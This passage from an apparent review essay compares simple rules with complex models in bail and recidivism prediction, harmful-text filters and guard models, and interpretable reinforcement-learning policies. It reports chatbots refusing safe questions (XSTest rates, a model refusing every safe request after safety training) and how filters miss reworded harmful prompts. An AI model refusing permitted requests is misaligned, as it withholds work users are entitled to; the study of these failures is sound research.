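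Jung and colleagues' results suggest that a simple rule would capture much of a gain like this. In their data, the two-feature score did almost exactly as well as a random forest with all 64 available features at every release rate. Much of the gain seems to come from treating similar people alike, and even a crude ranking corrects the inconsistencies in judges' decisions. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half, and judges released young defendants who had missed several court dates about as often as older ones who had missed one.

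It is less clear whether the result carries over to New York. Jung and colleagues left out violent offences and looked only at missed court dates, while Kleinberg's team also considered crime. Missed court dates may be a poor predictor of who will hurt someone. Someone would have to run both models on the same records to settle the question.

Jung and colleagues also tested their method on 21 public data sets, on subjects from heart disease to edible mushrooms, and there the random forest did predict better. Rules with at most five features and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87, about the same as logistic regression on all the features, compared with 0.92 for the random forest. The simple rules thus put 13% of pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order, and the random forest 8%. Jung and colleagues excluded tasks such as image recognition, where the gap would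 probably be wider.

They explain the small loss from rounding by treating it as noise added to a regression's scores:

AUROC after rounding = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC before) / √(1 + γ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the original scores among cases with the same outcome. On the 21 data sets, γ averaged 0.22, which lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88 and one of 0.70 to about 0.68. The formula covers the loss from simplifying a regression, but not what a random forest gains from combinations of features that a weighted sum can't represent.

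### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Research on re-arrest has concentrated on COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a secret formula to turn the answers to 137 questions into a risk score from 1 to 10. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The simpler formula was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to judge short descriptions of defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

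Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already matched COMPAS without any arithmetic. They used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, found this list:

1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
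3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

In ten-fold cross-validation, rule lists learned by CORELS correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS and 54% for always predicting no new charge. Random forests and seven other methods showed no statistically significant improvement over the lists. Comparing the lists with these methods is more informative than comparing them with COMPAS, because nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS knows whether it is a complex model or a long questionnaire scored with a simple formula. The lists also had an advantage over COMPAS because CORELS learned them from data on people in the same county and years as the test cases.

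Most programs that build trees or lists choose one condition at a time and never learn whether a better combination existed. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005 and about 6,200 training cases, an extra rule has to correct at least 32 errors to be worth including.

There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS discards many at once. Suppose each rule adds a penalty of 0.005 to a list's error rate, and the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 35% of people, for a total of 0.365. A partial list with two rules already misclassifies 36%. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier ones didn't cover, so they can't undo those errors, and the total can't fall below 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules.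 It also drops lists that only repeat the same rules in a worse order. Once every list has been examined or discarded, the best one found is certain to be optimal. CORELS generally finds this list in seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that it is optimal.

The certificate covers only errors on the training cases, for lists built from about 122 candidate conditions and at the chosen value of λ. Another kind of model could still perform better, and only the comparison with random forests and the other models provides evidence about that.

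A thorough search for rules can also improve on another simple rule, in this case a score that adds up three reasons for suspicion with weights of 3, 1 and 1. Angelino and colleagues used CORELS on records of 325,800 New York police stops. Officers found a weapon in 3.3% of them. To find about half the weapons, the existing score had to flag over 30% of the stops, while a CORELS list had to flag under 25%. These records again include only people whom officers had chosen to frisk or search.

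### More features and better rankings

The Broward records contain little that could have helped a more complex model. Lin and colleagues added records from two other states that covered 15 risk factors, including education, employment and drug use. Using all 15 factors instead of five hardly changed the accuracy of a logistic regression but improved its ranking of people by risk. Few people had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no", with or without the extra factors.

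In one of these states, only 9% of people returned to prison. The half that the 15-factor regression rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the half that an established checklist rated riskiest. That difference would matter to an agency that can supervise only half its caseload, but accuracy would not reveal it. The tie between predictions using two features and those using 137 may therefore partly reflect the use of accuracy as the measure and the poor quality of the records. A regression on 15 factors can still be inspected, though it is not a simple rule.

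Jung and colleagues divided their cases at random, and Angelino and colleagues used cross-validation within one county. Neither group tested a rule on cases from later years or another court, where changes in policing or in reminders about court dates could alter how well a prior record predicts re-arrest or a missed court date.

### Why nobody gets far above 70%

In the article Route Fifty carried, Farid suggested that the problem with COMPAS may be a limit on how accurately re-offending can be predicted, rather than a lack of sophistication. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, likewise found that logistic regression and random forests predict re-offending about equally well, with a typical AUROC of 0.74 across the studies.

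One cause is noise in the outcomes. If 40 of 100 people with identical records face a new charge, any rule that uses only those records must be wrong about at least 40 of them. CORELS uses this fact to discard rule lists, and this was its most effective shortcut on the Broward data.

Re-arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. Suppose 40 of 100 people commit an offence, and police arrest 20 of them and nobody else. A perfect predictor of crime would flag all 40 but appear wrong about the 20 who were not arrested, so its measured accuracy would be 80%. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model can raise its score by learning where the patrols go. Missed court dates are measured more reliably because the court itself records them.

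The ties between simple rules and complex models are good evidence that complex models add little predictive accuracy on these court records. They are weak evidence about less noisy tasks, because noisy outcomes shrink the differences between methods.

### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not re-offend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White ones. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among those who did re-offend, COMPAS rated White defendants as low risk almost twice as often as Black ones.

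An invented example shows how this can happen to a model that is equally accurate for both groups. Each group has 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face a new charge | 50 | 40 |
| Flagged, and face a new charge | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, but face none | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group 1 who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to get one. The false-alarm rate follows from the other quantities:

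false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × hit rate

If two groups differ in the share of people with a new charge, a model with equal hit rates and an equal share of correct flags in both groups must have unequal false-alarm rates, unless it makes no false alarms. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

The CORELS lists had almost the same pattern of errors by race as COMPAS, although they don't use race. Even when Angelino and colleagues made race available as a feature, no optimal list included it. The lists predict new charges from youth and past convictions, and Black people in the Broward data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for White people. Making the model readable did not reduce the disparity, but it let people see the source and debate whether a conviction should count for as much as it does.

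### Judges' own rules, and what happens when they override a score

Judges may already use simple rules. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found the same in records from two British courts. If so, a scoring rule beats judges because it uses better cues and applies them consistently, not because it is simpler.

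Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted small decision trees to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Houston. For 17 of the 21, a tree reproduced at least 85% of decisions. The magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always refuses would come close to that threshold overall. The result is also less impressive because Manchanda and colleagues had set aside the decisions that no good tree could reproduce, up to a third of one magistrate's cases.

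Their evidence on disagreement is stronger. Trees fitted to one magistrate's decisions did much worse on another's. In similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time but with each other only about 55%. The researchers read a sample of the decisions that the trees couldn't reproduce, and every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Judges do sometimes act on facts that a researcher can't see, as in the invented example with the 200 defendants.

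Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but may override it. Court records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, so they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. If one judge releases almost everyone in a risk band and another releases 60%, the first judge's cases show roughly what would have happened if the second had released the people he or she detained. They extrapolated from such differences and compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

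Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm and, in a survey, put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The judges who did worse also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

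For most judges, then, unrecorded impressions seem to add more noise than information, which makes Jung and colleagues' assumption about hidden traits easier to accept. But a ban on overrides would prevent judges who do better than the score from correcting it, and it would remove a check on wrong inputs. Angelino and colleagues note that, in serious criminal cases, courts have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors.

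## Filtering harmful text with word lists, small classifiers and language models

Words are less dependable cues than a missed court date, which counts against any defendant whatever else is on the record, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions for testing chatbots, contrasts a request to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with a request to "kill a person". A rule that looks only for "kill" treats both requests alike. Ignoring how cues depend on one another reduced take-the-best's accuracy only slightly on most small data sets, but with text it can reverse the answer.

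### How each filter reaches a verdict

A word list flags a text that contains a listed word or pattern, or more than a set number of them. A reviewer can see which word triggered the flag and delete it from the list.

A small linear classifier gives every word a weight, fitted to labelled examples, and adds up the weights of the words in the text. Many versions use TF-IDF, which first multiplies each word's count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word, so that words like "the" count for almost nothing. In an invented classifier that uses plain counts, the score starts at −1, "kill" adds 2, "person" adds 0.8, "Python" subtracts 2.5 and "process" subtracts 0.5. A request about killing a person scores 1.8, which gives an 86% probability of harm, and one about killing a Python process scores −2, which gives 12%. A reviewer can read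 what each word contributed, but the classifier isn't simple, because it may have tens of thousands of weights.

A language model processes the words together, so the effect of "kill" can change with what follows. Engineers can fine-tune one on labelled texts, or give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask for a verdict. A model built for this job is called a guard model. *Opir* (2026) describes how Meta made the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on examples from six categories of harm. Llama Guard labels a text safe or unsafe according to a policy in its prompt. A reviewer can read the policy and the verdict, but not the steps between them. Some guard models also write an explanation, but it may not describe what determined the verdict.

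### Negation, quotation and reclaimed words

Most tests of hate-speech filters use examples held out at random from the dataset used for training, so a filter can score well by relying on words that are common in that dataset's hateful posts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 3,728 short test cases in *HateCheck* to expose this. They interviewed 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate and chose 29 functions to test, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. Five people checked each label.

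The researchers tested two versions of the early language model BERT, fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two commercial filters, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
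| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All 29 tests | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The overall scores are misleading, because 69% of the cases are hateful and a filter that flags everything would beat both versions of BERT. The contrasts are more informative. Röttger and colleagues didn't test a word list, but one that contained every slur in the test would get all the insults right and all the reclaimed uses wrong, so it would average 50% on those two tests. None of the four filters averaged higher. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models had learned simple keyword rules to some extent.

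A linear classifier on single words can't handle negation, even with perfect training data. Suppose a positive score means hateful, "immigrants should die" scores a, "immigrants do matter" scores b, and adding "not" to either sentence changes its score by n. Classifying the first sentence and its negation correctly requires a > 0 and a + n < 0, so n must be negative. Doing the same for the second requires b < 0 and b + n > 0, so n must be positive. Counting pairs of neighbouring words, such as "not matter", removes the contradiction, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has up to 100 million ordered pairs, and the training data will have too few examples of most pairs to estimate their weights.

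BERT can represent negation but still failed, which suggests that the problem lies in its training data. The first version also classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. An editor might notice that a word list lacks insults against women, but finding the gap in BERT took a test.

A word list also has to be rebuilt for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests in each of nine languages and 25 in Mandarin. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent for them.

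### Safe questions that look unsafe

XSTest applies the same idea to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), video games and historical events, and 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Three of its creators judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Model in 2023 | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions refused |
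|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted to words such as "kill" even when the rest of the sentence made them harmless. Those models are now old, but some guard models still have this weakness. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard model ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones came from XSTest. Another guard model, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every combination of harmful and harmless prompts, so the problem is avoidable.

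In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues also compared their own reading of the answers with two automatic ways of spotting refusals: a list of openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and GPT-4 with written definitions. The list arguably did better. If partial refusals count as refusals, its total was closer than GPT-4's to the human total in seven of ten comparisons. But it wrongly counted some answers as refusals, including one that began by offering sympathy for a dead hamster, and it missed refusals in other wording. It counted 7.5% of Mistral 7B's answers to the unsafe questions as refusals, while the human readers counted 36%, including partial ones. Models phrase their refusals differently, so someone has to adapt the list by hand to each model.

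### Current guard models beside word-count classifiers

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare guard models with one another, and few include a word list or a linear classifier. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) make one of the few direct comparisons in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They trained a TF-IDF classifier on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and compared it with Llama Guard 3 on the same test prompts. They also trained a third filter on the same 4,000 examples, replacing TF-IDF's word counts with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a sentence's meaning.

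They tested the filters on prompts from familiar sources and on 2,248 reworded prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. The last column gives the share of harmful reworded prompts each filter catches when it wrongly flags about 4.5% of the harmless ones.

| Filter | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, reworded | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 24% |
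| Linear classifier on embeddings | 0.98–0.99 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 40% |

TF-IDF, which uses word counts, performs almost as well as Llama Guard, a model with 8 billion weights, on familiar prompts. All three filters get much worse when the prompts are reworded, and TF-IDF falls furthest behind. Llama Guard differs from TF-IDF in its training data as well as in reading words in context, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of context. The embedding classifier learned from the same examples as TF-IDF and closes more than half of TF-IDF's gap with Llama Guard in prompts caught.

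These rates would produce many false alarms in use. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful and as hard to detect as the reworded prompts, TF-IDF would catch 24 and Llama Guard 40, and each would raise about 446 false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are right, would be 5% for TF-IDF and 8% for Llama Guard.

Researchers often combine precision with recall, another name for the hit rate, into one score:

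F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, show how much the choice of measure matters. On posts from Gab and Reddit, a classifier using weighted word counts (TF-IDF) was 88.9% accurate. The best language model, gpt-oss-20b, was 91.9% accurate, and Gemma-7B only 85.6%. On sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the TF-IDF classifier was 89.7% accurate and gpt-oss-20b 93.2%. But only 11% of those sentences are hateful, so a filter that never flags anything would be 89.1% accurate. The differences are larger in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. The TF-IDF classifier scored 0.56 and gpt-oss-20b 0.82, while the filter that never flags anything would score 0.47.

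Nge and colleagues also report that the TF-IDF classifier reached 98.2% accuracy on Stormfront after they added altered copies of texts to its training data. The jump is surprisingly large and needs to be replicated on new data. No model in their standard comparison reached a macro F1 of 0.5 on tweets that only imply hate.

The definition of harm affects the gap too. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) compared 38 models and found a small difference on 48,049 posts, with an F1 of 92.6% for the language model RoBERTa and 89.6% for CatBoost, which builds many decision trees from TF-IDF values. Its hateful class included tweets that were merely offensive, which made up 69% of the class. Rude words are good evidence that a tweet is offensive. *HateCheck* used some of the same tweets to train BERT but counted the offensive ones as not hateful, a distinction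 that single words capture less well.

Learned filters also fail outside the topics they were built for. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests filters on harmful requests about finance, medicine and law. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the small toxicity classifiers in Detoxify scored between 0.3% and 0.6%, while a guard model trained for these fields scored above 91% in each field. Harmful financial advice need not contain abusive language. Even on general requests, a filter's score can depend more on the test set than on the model. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 99.5% for Llama Guard 3 on one set and 54.0% on another.

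### Cost, and using a word list first

A word list needs almost no computing. Guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 0.05 to 0.09 seconds per prompt in one of the 2026 tests. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), from a company that sells such filters, reported times of up to 3.7 seconds for guard models and 7.88 seconds for a general-purpose model prompted to reason first. Light classifiers took less than 0.1 seconds.

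Cost matters most when a developer has to screen the vast collections of text used to train language models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several filters at Anthropic for removing information about weapons of mass destruction. On artificial test documents, a large prompted model had an F1 of 0.96 and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. On real training documents, the small model worked better alone than with the large one as a second check, possibly because real documents differ from artificial ones. Adding a list of dangerous names did not consistently improve the results. They gave no F1 score for the list because they designed it to cover only some of the harmful text.

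EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* uses a word list to decide which documents need a closer look. The procedure amounts to a fast-and-frugal tree with a learned second question:

1. Does the document contain at least two blocked terms? If no, keep it.
2. Does a fine-tuned language model rate it as harmful? If yes, remove it. If no, keep it.

The word list clears about 90% of documents, so the language model reads only the remaining tenth. The list can wrongly flag many harmless documents because the language model corrects those errors, but any harmful document the list misses never reaches the language model. If the list flagged 95% of harmful documents and the language model recognised 90% of those, the filter would remove 85.5% of harmful documents.

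### Written propositions with fitted weights

Short written rules can also help to train a chatbot. Developers usually ask people to compare answers, then fit a reward model to their preferences and use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score highly on it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced the safety part of those preferences with rules but kept the human comparisons of helpfulness. Their method has four steps.

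1. Researchers write propositions about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or refuses. They also write rules for which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.
2. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's instructions.
3. A language model writes four answers of different quality to each prompt, and an algorithm fits the weights so that better answers score higher.
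4. During training, the chatbot receives the total reward R = R_help + Σ w_i φ_i, where R_help is the score from the helpfulness model, φ_i the grader's probabilities and related features, and w_i their weights.

For each pair of answers, the fitting step penalises max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), where R is an answer's total reward. The penalty is zero when the better answer's reward is at least 1 higher. For example, if a polite refusal of a dangerous request has a total reward of 2.5 and a preachy refusal has 1.7, the difference is 0.8. The penalty is then 0.2, and the algorithm will tend to make the weight on preachiness more negative. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, and a laptop can fit them in minutes.

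Members of the research team then judged answers from three chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules gave the best balance between avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, but human data gave the safest answers. F1 weights the two goals equally, so a developer who considers one unsafe answer much worse than one needless refusal could prefer the human data. The human data also had to be corrected, because the first chatbot trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the comparisons had shown a refusal as the wrong answer. With written rules, the researchers could penalise such refusals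 directly.

Fitting the weights mattered mainly for the style of refusals. In a test on smaller models, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, in equal steps from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content. The F1 score was 93.1% with these weights and 94.1% with fitted ones, a difference within the margin of error. But when a request called for a firm refusal, 2.9% of answers had the ideal style with hand-set weights, compared with 76.7% with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised their share to 67.5%, so much of the difference seems to come from the overall size of the weights.

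An engineer can read which propositions raised or lowered a reward, but can't inspect how the grader, a language model, decided that an answer was "judgmental", and has to trust it. The largest grader was right about 93.6% of the propositions in the hand-labelled answers, some of which had been used to tune its instructions. The next largest was right about 74.8%, and the smallest was right less than half the time. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests under the same written rules. The rules also apply only during training, and the finished chatbot is a learned policy that doesn't use them when it answers.

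## Small trees and programs against neural networks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce simple policies as well as neural networks. Trial and error can set the weights of a simple formula, and a decision tree can be trained to imitate a trained network. Researchers have mostly compared such policies with networks in simulators and games. In these closed-loop tests, each action affects the next situation, so a policy that copies nearly all of a network's actions can still fail if its few errors lead it into unfamiliar situations.

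### Linear policies for simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose hopping, walking and swimming robots became a standard test for reinforcement learning. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) replaced the usual neural network with a linear policy, in which the torque at each joint is a weighted sum of measurements such as joint positions and speeds, plus a constant. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 17 measurements and 6 joints, so its policy has 102 weights and 6 constants. They also tried a richer policy that takes a weighted sum of random wave-shaped functions of the measurements. The table gives the rewards.

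| Task | Linear policy | Random features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy scored within 1% of the network on two tasks, 6% to 14% lower on three and much higher on one. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the network scores in February 2017 from earlier results on the website of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks.

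A year later, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) simplified the training as well. Its method makes a small random change to all the weights, runs the robot once with that change and once with the opposite change, and moves the weights towards whichever earned more reward, taking a larger step when the two rewards differ more. With a few refinements, this produced linear policies with an average reward of over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest then reported. However, the results depended heavily on chance, and many training runs produced policies with much lower rewards.

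Neither paper shows that a linear policy is enough for walking in general. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that the simulated robots always started in nearly the same position and that a trial ended when the robot fell, so a policy only had to keep a regular stride going. After a small push the walker fell and couldn't get up, and the swimmer couldn't turn when its heading changed. When they made the tasks harder, for example by starting the walker on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward but walked less efficiently than the network. The policy with 500 random features did best. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey that discusses the random-search results, concludes that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

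Later work found limits to linear policies. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that they are unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies trained to imitate an expert did reasonably well on several MuJoCo robots, but not on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable training time. Neural networks have also improved on some tasks. A network used as a teacher in 2026 scored 8,898 on a newer version of HalfCheetah, about twice the linear policy's score in 2017.

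### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted policies whose safety they could prove. Decision trees are hard to train directly by trial and error, so their method, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate a neural network.

1. Train a neural network until it performs well, and obtain an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual.
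2. Run the network in the simulator and record each situation it meets, together with its action.
3. Give each situation the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network continues as usual and min Q(s, a) is the total after the worst possible action. Draw a training set in which situations appear in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
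5. Run the tree in the simulator, record the situations that it meets, label them with the action the network would have taken, add them to the collection and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 5 addresses the usual weakness of imitation learning, which is that an expert's records contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. When a bad tree makes mistakes that lead to a difficult state, the network provides the actions needed to recover.

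The weights matter because some mistakes reduce the expected reward far more than others. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Suppose that when the pole is upright, the better push leads to an expected reward of 100 and the worse push to 99, because there is time to correct the mistake. The weight is then 1. If the pole is tipping and the expected rewards are 100 and 5, the weight is 95. A tree with few branches will then use them mainly for states where the pole is tipping.

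Bastani and colleagues measured the effect on the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The table gives the number of nodes (questions and final decisions) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | Same method without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, the last point took six times as many nodes as the first 20. The tree size needed for other tasks varied widely. A tree with a single test was enough for a perfect score on cart-pole, while a tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the corresponding neural network.

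A tree with 769 nodes can be inspected, but it isn't simple. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through deep trees themselves, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires.

VIPER has to run unfinished trees, which is harmless in a game but could harm patients in a hospital. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, instead train a linear policy on recorded experience. Like VIPER, their method gives more weight to situations where the choice of action matters, such as the few moments in financial trading when prices move sharply. They report that it can do better than plain copying. But the records can't contain situations that only the new policy would get into, so the problem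 of recovering from them remains.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Each path through a tree is a series of tests such as "is the ball less than 12 units from the left?", so it covers a box-shaped region in which the policy always takes the same action. If the physics within each region is linear, a program can write the whole system as linear inequalities and search for a case that breaks a safety requirement. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but a network with 100 hidden units that can each be on or off could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, although far fewer may occur in practice.

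Bastani and colleagues tried to verify a decision tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The tree had 31 nodes and had played 50 perfect games, which is still compatible with a loss rate of up to about 6%. The checking program found that the paddle can move back and forth and miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. After they either added one question at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

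The original network did not lose in that case, so the tree had introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network would lose in other cases. For safety, a slightly worse policy with faults that people can find and repair may be preferable to one that has only passed tests.

The proofs apply to models of the systems. The simplified Pong model has no friction and no error in measuring the ball. The cart-pole proof covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In another cart-pole task, the reward only required the pole not to fall. The tree and the network both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, meaning that the pole didn't settle upright. To get a tree they could prove stable, Bastani and colleagues had to start again with a different teacher, a controller from classical engineering.

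They also measured how far a situation in the original Pong can change before the policy chooses another action. This took under three seconds per situation for the 769-node tree. For a network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four situations and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the difference is partly due to the tools, so they reject verification time as a measure of how much easier trees are to interpret than networks.

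### Sixteen tasks and 40,000 small policies

Kohler and colleagues compared many kinds of policy without paying people to read them. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, with no loops or shortcuts. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. The two measures can rank policies differently, because choosing an action takes only one path through a tree but uses all of a network's weights. Trees ran faster than networks in these tests, but a small network could be a shorter program than a large tree.

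They used versions of VIPER's method to distill networks into about 40,000 policies. These policies were linear formulas, trees of up to 128 nodes, trees that test weighted sums, and networks with at most two layers of 16 units. The 16 tasks were eight classic control problems, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games.

On the classic problems, small policies almost always matched their teachers. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average, though some did well on individual tasks. The best compromise between size and score came from trees in Pong and from a small network in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently. No small policy reached the required score in the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions.

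Whether a small policy counts as successful depends on the threshold. Kohler and colleagues set it at 3,000 for HalfCheetah, far below what strong networks achieve. The failure in Seaquest is also limited evidence against trees, because the largest tree tested had 128 nodes and the study made only about 400 policies for all the Atari games, compared with 35,000 for the classic problems. VIPER's tree that plays Pong perfectly would have been too large to include.

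Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict from a task's properties how interpretable its good policies would be. The number of inputs was by far the most important property for predicting running time. This is partly because a linear formula with 180 inputs takes more multiplications than one with four, but the extra work still matters to anyone calculating by hand.

### Cutting branches that are seldom used

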